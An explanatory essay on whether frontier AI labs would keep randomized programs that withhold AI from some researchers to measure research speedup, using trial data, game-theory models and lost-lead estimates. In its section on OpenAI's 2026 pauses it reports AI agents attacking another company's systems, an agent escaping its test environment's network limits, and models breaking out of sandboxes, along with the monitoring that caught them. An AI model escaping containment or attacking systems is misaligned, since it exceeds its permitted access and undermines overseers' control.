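# Would frontier AI labs keep withholding AI from some of their researchers to measure its effect during a close race?

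## What a withholding program is and what it would measure

A withholding program is an ongoing experiment that a frontier lab runs on its own research to measure how much AI speeds up that research. The lab repeatedly picks some of its research work at random, has people do it without AI tools while everyone else works as usual, and compares the two sets of work. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The withheld share is the fraction of a lab's research time that goes without AI at any moment.

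People want to measure how much AI helps AI research because the help could compound. AI tools now help researchers propose ideas, design and run experiments, and analyze the results, and they help most with coding. If the help is large, better models arrive sooner and then help more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that dangerous capabilities could then arrive before the defenses against them, and faster than institutions can respond. Anthropic has a threshold for this acceleration in its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which risks a lab measures and what it does when they reach a certain level. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the lab crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the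 reason.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Single experiments that withhold AI from some people to measure its effect are called "human uplift studies". A permanent program of them inside a frontier lab has no settled name and almost no literature of its own, so the arguments about it rest largely on evidence from one-off trials and from other commitments that labs have made.

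### Why the assignment has to be random

People choose which tasks to do with AI, so simply comparing those tasks with the ones they did without it would give a misleading measure of its effect. In an analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out that people turn to AI only where they expect it to help, so the time saved on those tasks overstates the gain over a whole working day. People with AI also take on less valuable tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

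Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal estimate, noted that contributors did not necessarily do eight times as much research, since AI may write more lines for the same function or write code that hardly matters.

Random assignment avoids the bias from people choosing which tasks to use AI on. Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, but it gets done only once, so nobody sees both. If a coin flip decides which tasks go without AI, the two groups will be alike on average in difficulty, urgency and how well they suit AI, including in ways that nobody thought to record. If the tasks without AI then take three times as many hours, only AI can explain the gap, chance aside, and the labor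 uplift is three.

Labor uplift is how many times as much research work a person gets done per hour with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares an uplift of four to all the technical staff working four hours for every hour that passes, without tiring.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran the clearest worked example between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip assign each task. On one side developers could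 use any AI tool they liked, or none; on the other they could use no generative AI at all, though ordinary search engines stayed available. They recorded their screens and reported their hours. The measure was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

so that a value of −50% would mean AI halved the time.

Across 246 tasks of about two hours each, S was +19%, so the developers were slower with AI and their labor uplift was about 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

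This measurement is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which labs have since replaced several times. The developers were also working on large, old codebases, with more knowledge of the code than any AI had. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than the first trial had found, but refusals to work without AI had made its second trial of this unreliable.

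The study's design has held up better than its estimate. Developers fixed the list of tasks before the tasks were randomly assigned, so AI use could not inflate the count by splitting one job into three. The AI side happened to get slightly harder tasks, and the raw gap was 34%. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to correct for difficulty, which reduced the gap to 19%. They also used screen recordings to check whether people kept to the rules, and found three cases of cheating in 54 of them. A lab would need some equivalent of all these measures, starting with a definition of "without AI" that its staff could follow.

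The gap between how people thought AI affected their speed and its measured effect is probably the best reason to run a withholding program. These were experienced people judging their own work on projects they knew intimately, and they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Researchers at a lab in 2026 may not be equally wrong, since they have far more practice with far better tools, but their confidence alone is weak evidence.

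### Tasks, people or periods

METR's trial randomized by task. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, so differences in skill between developers mostly dropped out of the comparison. The design's weakness is that developers can leave out tasks they dread doing by hand, and the trial then misses the tasks on which AI helps most. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks missing from an experiment differ from those in it.

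A lab could instead randomize by person, so that some researchers use AI for everything and others for nothing. METR expects this to ease the problem with tasks but worsen the problem with people, because the researchers who rely on AI most are the least willing to risk being assigned to the group without it. Randomizing by person also makes an effect harder to detect, since a lab has far fewer researchers than tasks and researchers differ a great deal from one another.

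In return, the design can show effects on longer stretches of work, which timing single tasks would miss. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave its coding agent, Claude Code, to 400 randomly chosen social scientists. Over the next half year, they began 14% more empirical projects than a comparison group but finished no more papers for journals or the web.

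In a trial randomized by period, a whole team goes without AI for a randomly chosen period, such as a week, and then goes back to using it. There seems to be no published trial of this kind on AI and research speed. The closest design is the phased rollout, in which groups get a tool at different dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists phased rollouts among the remedies drawn from interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies.

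Withholding AI from the whole team for a week at a time would appeal to a lab because it reduces leakage. A researcher who goes without AI alone can still use a script that a colleague's AI wrote, which shrinks the measured effect. But a year allows at most 52 weekly readings, one hardware failure can ruin a reading, and staff who know that AI returns on Monday may put off tedious jobs until then.

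### Why one trial would not do

According to Kwa's figures, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. Even if only part of that rise is real, the results of a trial that finished at the end of 2025 would have been out of date by the next summer.

A change of model alone can change how fast people work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a piece of model-training code, using either an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows how much the tools improved but not how much either one helps compared with having no AI.

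Paskov and colleagues heard the same worry from practitioners, that when models change mid-study, it is unclear what the study measured. One remedy they list is to freeze the model version until the study ends, which can work when the question is about one particular model. But a lab that did this would be measuring a model its researchers had stopped using, so it would have to keep withholding AI and measure the effect again with each new generation.

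The amount of withholding needed depends on how noisy the work is. METR's trial split 246 tasks almost evenly between work with and without AI, and its interval ran from 2% to 39% slower with AI. If a lab's tasks were equally noisy and the true uplift were three, a trial of that size would give an interval of roughly 2.6 to 3.5, which is precise enough for most purposes. A lab could also withhold AI from only 5% of tasks, but the same precision would then take about 1,280 tasks, including 64 done without AI. Research projects at a lab can take weeks, while METR's tasks took two hours, so even 64 projects could take a while to complete, and the next model may arrive before the trial ends.

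### Labor uplift is not progress acceleration

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them writing code and five waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but the training run takes as long as before, the project takes five and a half weeks, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five weeks, so it could be at most twice as fast.

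A withholding trial that timed the hours people spent coding would report ten. One that timed the same project from start to finish would report 1.8. Neither figure is the progress acceleration, which is how many times faster a lab's models improve than they did before AI contributed much to the research. That also depends on how much computing power the lab has for experiments and training, and on whether good ideas are getting harder to find. (Real researchers don't sit idle during a training run, of course. They start another project, and then both projects compete for the same chips.)

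Labor uplift can be much larger than the speedup in overall progress. Kwa put the labor uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 in mid-2026, a few months after the company had said that its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. Kwa considered these figures consistent because progress depends on computing power as well as labor. Cotra, also at METR, estimated with a lot of uncertainty that doubling progress would take a labor uplift of about four to nine at the start, and perhaps ten by now. So a lab that measured a labor uplift of three could not claim that its AI models were improving three times as fast. It would first need a model of how labor turns into progress, and people disagree about that model.

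Withholding would measure the value of AI to the lab's staff today, which is narrower than AI's total effect since it arrived. A researcher who gives up AI for a month in 2026 still relies on code, internal tools and colleagues' results that AI helped produce, and so works faster than they would have in 2022. Lost practice has the opposite effect. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it to get explanations. People who have handed over their coding to AI for a year may be slower by hand than they once were.

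A withholding program would also provide little information about projects that AI agents carry out with hardly any human involvement. Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, which would provide some of this information.

### What labs do at present

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any frontier lab runs a standing withholding program. The two randomized Anthropic trials described above measured social scientists' output and how developers learn, not the speed of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has studied its own staff through surveys, including one of 132 engineers and researchers. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Chan and colleagues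 recommend that companies track randomized comparisons, but warn that these take much more effort than surveys and that the results are hard to compare over time.

The public record has large gaps, though. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes "AI speedup analyses", without details of how Anthropic made them, and doesn't include a withholding trial. Paskov and colleagues managed to interview only one person from industry, and 3 of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be published. Most of the available evidence concerns Anthropic, and Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind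 could be running something like a withholding trial in private.

If no lab is running such a program, the slowdown it would cause may be part of the reason. Researchers work more slowly without AI, and the more AI helps, the more progress a lab loses for each hour they work without it. A lab's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival in capability, and a withholding program would use up some of that lead every month. The dispute is over whether a lab would keep accepting that loss to measure AI's effect while a rival is close behind.

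## The view that a lab acting alone would end the program

On the pessimistic view, a lab in a close race would stop its withholding program even if its leaders thought the results were worth having. Nobody seems to have published this argument about withholding programs in particular. It rests on models of AI races, in which caution slows a lab down, and on what labs did with other burdensome promises.

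### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs are about equally advanced and each runs a withholding program. Each must decide whether to continue or stop without knowing what the other will do. A lab that continues gains 2 from the results, because it learns how fast AI is speeding up its research and can plan around that. It loses 1 because withholding AI delays its products and revenue. If only one lab continues, it also falls behind, so it loses another 4 and its rival gains 4. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter.

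| | Lab B continues | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A continues | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −3, B gets 4 |
| Lab A stops | A gets 4, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A lab that continues alone gets 2 − 1 − 4 = −3. If both continue, they slow down equally and neither falls behind, so each gets 2 − 1 = 1.

Lab A does better by stopping, whatever Lab B does. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 4 by stopping. If B stops, A gets −3 by continuing and 0 by stopping. B is in the same position, so both labs stop and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get if both continued. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither lab is reckless or thinks the measurement is worthless. An informal promise to continue doesn't help much, since a lab that trusts its rival to continue gets 4 by stopping and only 1 by continuing.

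To see which assumption does the work, call the value of the results V, the direct cost of delay D and the cost of falling behind R. If the rival continues, the lab compares V − D with R. If the rival stops, it compares V − D − R with 0. In both cases it continues only if

$$V - D > R.$$

With the numbers above, that would require 1 to be greater than 4. Even if the program had no direct downside, its benefit of 2 would still be less than the loss of 4 from falling behind. If that loss were less than 1, both labs would continue without an agreement. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a lab puts more at stake in the race by running the program than it gains from the results.

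That claim needs support, because withholding AI from a small share of the work may not change who is ahead. R is the value of being ahead multiplied by the chance that the delay makes the lab lose its lead. If being ahead is worth 40 and the chance is one in ten, R is 4. If the chance is one in fifty, R is 0.8 and both labs continue. How much delay a program would cause is a separate question, but a lab with a year's lead can be delayed longer without falling behind than a lab with two weeks' lead.

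The game also assumes that each lab keeps its results to itself and that the labs choose only once. If the labs published their results, and one lab's results were just as useful to the other, a lab that stopped while its rival continued would get 6 instead of 4. If the labs chose again every month and could see each other's choices, continuing could be rational for both, which is the hope behind joint commitments.

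### The same problem with safety as a dial

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a richer version of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams.

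Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. Against that, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two balance, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

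or full safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), each team settles on s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the chance of disaster down to zero.

Safety in this model has the same role as the withholding program in the two-lab game, since everyone would like more of it but each team gains by having a little less than its rivals. The model also lets teams cut safety by degrees, and they cut it only part of the way unless capability hardly matters to who wins. Applied to withholding, this suggests that a lab under pressure would reduce its withheld share from, say, 5% to 2% before it abolished the program. When μ is large enough, differences in capability decide the race, so a team gains too little by cutting safety and everyone takes full precautions. For the same reason,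 labs that were months apart would probably keep a program that used up only a few days of lead. So *Racing to the Precipice* supports the pessimistic view only for close races in which the delay is large enough to matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when each team knows its own capability, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks. A withholding program would give a lab this kind of information about itself, and publishing the results would inform rivals too. But the main reason to want the measurement is to help make AI safer, and nobody in the model can use information that way, so the finding is little more than a warning about side effects.

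### What labs did with promises that cost them speed

Anthropic's original safety framework included the kind of promise that the two-lab game predicts won't last. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

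Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development closely resembles the game. The company described a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

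The promises that Anthropic retained also fit the game. It still commits to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it also commits to delay, if necessary, until its own measures match theirs. In the game's terms, Anthropic will accept the burden when R is small or when its rivals accept it too. It makes no firm promise for a close race against a less careful rival, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

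Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on a political climate hostile to regulation and on tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for any company to build alone. The staff member who led the revision, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had pushed for it for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. By Anthropic's own account, no rival had yet forced the choice on it, so it changed the rule in anticipation. A company also has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for a promise it no longer wants to keep, so the stated reasons are only moderate evidence about the real ones.

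The policy's history of routine measurement is probably more relevant to a withholding program than the pause clause is. Anthropic originally had to repeat its comprehensive model assessments after at most three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, saying the shorter interval forced teams to test often instead of well. In the same revision it replaced some fixed quantities, including a rule to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, with general requirements. Anthropic continued to measure its models and in some ways expanded the work. It now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. But it loosened the original schedule and dropped some fixed numbers, and a withholding program consists mostly of a fixed number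 and a schedule.

None of those changes required a rival, and neither did another problem that Anthropic described. Laboratory trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A lab could sincerely end a withholding program for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard but isn't evidence that it has done so. The safeguards it covers are meant to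 prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people. If a lab reserves the right to relax those when a rival is less careful, it's hard to see why it would treat a research experiment as more binding.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power to a safety team is the nearest precedent for withholding AI from a fixed share of researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Rival labs were probably at most an indirect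 cause. The team competed for chips with OpenAI's other projects, which a race makes more urgent. Outsiders also had no way to track the team's allocation, so the shortfall became public only when people left.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also taken expensive steps alone. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that. The company said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic did not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts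 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down.

A second pause came within weeks. On September 11 Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI then paused alone, after one of its agents got around the network limits of its test environment on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until October 1. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, adds that OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government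 sites*, reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again.

These pauses look like mistakes in the two-lab game, because OpenAI knowingly gave up speed while a close rival kept going. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that the company said the pause hurt it competitively and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

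Either falling behind hurts labs less than the pessimists assume, or acting alone was worth more to OpenAI than a V of 2. Both explanations have some support. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026), which suggests that at least one leader doesn't put the race above everything. The delay also did less damage than it might have. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, shows that OpenAI was already preparing its new model for release two weeks after announcing the first pause.

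Other unilateral steps were smaller. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability work and paused some inessential training after its own models broke out of test environments. In November OpenAI published internal measurements of how its models had improved at predicting text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI volunteered a measurement of its own progress at some competitive disadvantage, which is part of what a withholding program would require. But it already had those numbers and didn't have to slow any research to get them.

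### Why a pause is easier to keep up than a program

A pause slows a lab much more per day than the program would. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether, while a lab with a withheld share of 5% would continue all its work and do a twentieth of its research without AI. If the daily slowdown were what mattered, a lab that could tolerate the pauses could easily tolerate the program.

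OpenAI's pauses differ from a withholding program partly in what the lab gained from them. After an incident, carrying on as before is risky, because the next escape may do more damage and lawmakers are already watching. Suppose that fixing the problem is worth 8 to the lab, with the other numbers in the game unchanged. Pausing alone then yields 8 − 1 − 4 = 3, against 0 for doing nothing, so the lab pauses whatever its rival does. A withholding program has no incident to make it urgent, its results arrive slowly and may be ambiguous, and much of their value may go to people outside the lab.

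The length of the commitment also matters. Whoever approved the pauses could expect them to end when the new safeguards were ready, and they lasted about 25 days in total. A lab would have to keep renewing a program with no end date through every rival's launch and every change of management, while giving up more by withholding AI as AI improves. For illustration, if the lab had a 95% chance of renewing the program each month, the program would have a 54% chance of lasting a year and a 29% chance of lasting two, so it could end even if no one was ever strongly against it.

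A withholding program is also easier to end quietly. A lab that ran one as an internal project could exempt one team with urgent work, then another, without telling anyone. By contrast, OpenAI announced its pauses, and journalists covered them. Anthropic has to publish each change to its safety framework, which is partly why so many people noticed the revision in February.

The best evidence against the pessimistic view is therefore the monitoring that OpenAI introduced along with the pauses. Automated systems now watch its models during training and testing, which OpenAI estimated adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models covered. OpenAI adopted the monitoring alone and set no end date, and The Next Web reported that the company wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI later argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation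 should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. So a lab in a close race can accept an open-ended cost that its rivals haven't agreed to share.

But the monitoring quickly proved useful in a way that a withholding program could not. When the agent got out in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI needs that protection to keep training at all. The monitoring is also only a few months old, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would keep it through a year in which nothing went wrong. A withholding program would have no incidents to catch, so its survival would be in doubt from the start unless the lab's leaders came to depend on its results for decisions they had to make anyway.

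## How much lead a withholding program would cost

In the two-lab game, whether a lab keeps its program depends on how far behind the program puts it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that delay, but Cotra's reasoning about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers supports a rough one. On that basis, withholding AI from 5% of research time would set a lab back by about a week of progress a year, as long as the people without AI don't delay everyone else. If they do, it could set the lab back by two months.

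### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and asked how much faster its researchers would have to work to produce that. Models improve both because labs train them with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. AI research help speeds up only the algorithms, so they have to improve more than twice as fast for models to improve twice as fast overall. Cotra put the figure at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, then widened it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

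Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as labor, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally and used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If both powers are one half, four times the labor on the same chips yields twice the discoveries. So she squared her range of 2 to 3 and got a labor uplift of about 4 to 9.

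That uplift is enough to double progress only at the start, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each later improvement takes more work. Labs used to offset this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. They still hire at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra guessed that the necessary uplift had reached about 10 by November 2026, though she thought much higher or lower figures were plausible. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12, which is some support, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on people's estimates of their own speed.

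### From withheld hours to lost days

A simple version of this reasoning needs only two inputs. Let u be the labor uplift and a the share of progress before AI that came from research and not from added computing power. Then the progress acceleration P is

$$P = (1-a) + a\sqrt{u}.$$

The first term is progress from added computing power, which continues as before. The second is progress from research, which grows with the square root of labor. With u = 9, research goes three times as fast. If it used to supply half of all progress, P is 1/2 + 3/2 = 2. If it supplied two thirds, P is 1/3 + 2, or about 2.3. (These values of a match Cotra's figures: for progress to double, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if a is 1/2 and 2.5 times as fast if a is 2/3.)

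Now suppose the lab withholds AI from a share s of its research time. An hour with AI produces u units of work and an hour without it produces 1, so the average falls from u to

$$u(1-s) + s.$$

If s is 5%, average labor drops from 9 to 8.6, and its square root drops from 3 to about 2.93. With a = 1/2, P falls from 2 to about 1.97, so the lab improves its models 1.7% more slowly. After a year, the lab is six days behind where it would otherwise have been.

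| Withheld share | Days lost per year if a = 1/2 | Days lost per year if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 70 | 80 |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody outside the labs has good estimates of u or a, and the formula treats research hours as interchangeable, which they aren't.

The calculation does show that the cost has a ceiling. The share of labor that the lab loses is

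$$\frac{s(u-1)}{u} = s\left(1 - \frac{1}{u}\right),$$

which is always less than s. A 5% program loses 2.5% of the lab's labor when the uplift is 2, 4.4% when it is 9 and 4.95% when it is 100. A researcher without AI can't lose more than their whole output, however good the AI gets. Progress falls by an even smaller percentage than labor because the chips keep running, so in this formula a 5% program can never cost much more than nine days a year. The program does get more expensive as AI improves, as the pessimists expect, but at an uplift of 9 it already costs most of what it ever could.

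The ceiling also means that the lead lost depends little on the uplift, which is the least certain number. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. With a = 1/2, those figures imply an uplift of 1.4 to 23. Across that range, the lead lost to a 5% program only rises from one and a half days to just over seven.

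### Kwa's lower estimate of uplift

Kwa's July 2026 estimate of 2.5 is a useful check because it comes from different evidence. Kwa started with the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic, and assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI and that AI sped up nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, these assumptions give an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

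Kwa found that the uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, such as thinking about what to try next. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and the time saved brings the uplift to about 2.75. If they are close substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, a coding speedup of about 4 is enough to explain the output, and the uplift is about 3.1. The range is this narrow partly by coincidence, because the effect of substitution almost cancels out when output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to 8.

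Other adjustments lower the uplift more. If AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for the middle of that range would leave an uplift of about 2. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought the estimate relied too heavily on one metric and that researchers might be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would be an uplift of 1.6 by Kwa's square-root rule.

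Kwa's figure covers only coding agents in the second quarter, while Cotra's covers all of AI's help several months and several models later. Still, 2.5 and 10 are far apart, and a lab's estimate of the lead it would lose by withholding AI might differ just as much depending on which figure it used.

A lower uplift doesn't reduce the lost lead, at least if labor matters as much as Kwa thought it might. Kwa estimated overall progress with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress grows with labor to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of about 3.5 would double progress. At Kwa's uplift of 2.5, a 5% program would reduce the lab's labor by 3% and its progress by 1.7%, or six days a year. That is the same as in the example with an uplift of 9, because the lab loses less labor but each lost hour matters more. With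 the square-root formula, Kwa's 2.5 gives a loss of about four days.

### What would make the cost trivial

If the uplift is low, the program would reduce a lab's lead only slightly. At Rush's implied uplift of 1.6, a 5% program would set the lab back about two days a year. The lab would also have less need to measure such a small effect.

A lab would also lose little lead if chips hold research back more than labor does. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers about a hypothetical burst of automated research, found that most considered the running time of experiments the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. If so, a researcher who works more slowly mostly shortens the queue. Lowering the power on labor from one half to one fifth, with the uplift still at 9, reduces the lead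 lost to a 5% program to about two days a year. But under that assumption, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 100 to 240. Even Anthropic's staff report nothing close to that, so if AI has doubled the company's progress, chips probably don't constrain it that tightly.

Research has diminishing returns, so a lab that has fallen slightly behind has easier ideas left to find. Its new chips also arrive on the same dates as before. A program that runs for years should therefore add fewer days of delay in its third year than in its first. Better models speed up the work on their successors, but that wouldn't make an existing delay grow in days. If progress depends only on how good the lab's models already are, a lab that reaches one model a week late will also reach the next one a week late, even if the program has ended by then. Still, a week's delay matters more when progress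 is faster, because a rival can do more in that time.

A lab could also withhold only its newest model and let people keep the previous one. In METR's pilot, the newer of two Anthropic models gave a speedup of 1.8 over the older one. If that held across all research, people restricted to the older model would lose 44% of their output instead of 89%, and a 5% program would shorten the lab's lead by about three days. The lab would learn how much the newest model added, but not how much AI helps in total.

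A lab can make up some of the remaining lost time by spending money on more researchers. At an uplift of 9, a lab with a 5% program would need 4.7% more researchers to do as much work as before. Hiring them would not recover all the lost time, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched AI's speedup by hiring any number of people.

### What would make it prohibitive

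The mistake that would lose a lab the most time is an easy one, which is to withhold AI from a fixed share of its tasks instead of its hours. Withholding AI from 5% of tasks takes up far more than 5% of the lab's time, because those tasks take much longer without AI. At an uplift of 9, out of every 100 tasks, the 95 with AI take 95 units of time and the other five take 45. The tasks without AI then take up 45 of 140 units, or 32% of the lab's time, and the lab loses six to seven weeks a year to the program. The loss also no longer has a ceiling, because the tasks done by hand take up more of the lab's time as AI improves. To keep to 5% of research time, the lab could withhold AI from only about one task in 170, and it would have to lower that proportion with every better model. A lab should therefore budget a withholding program in hours, although the trial will then finish fewer tasks without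 AI than it would with a fixed share of tasks, and will take longer to give a precise answer.

Withholding AI from some researchers could also slow down teammates who have to wait for their work. Suppose the lab assigns 5% of its researchers to work without AI and everyone works in teams of ten. About 40% of the teams will have at least one member without AI. If each team could go no faster than its slowest member, 40% of the lab would slow to its speed before AI, and the program would set the lab back around two months a year instead of a week. Real teams would lose less time because they would move urgent work to someone who still had AI, but that would spoil the comparison by leaving the least important tasks to the people without it. Withholding AI from whole teams would avoid both problems and reduce the delay to about a week, but the lab would have far fewer units to compare.

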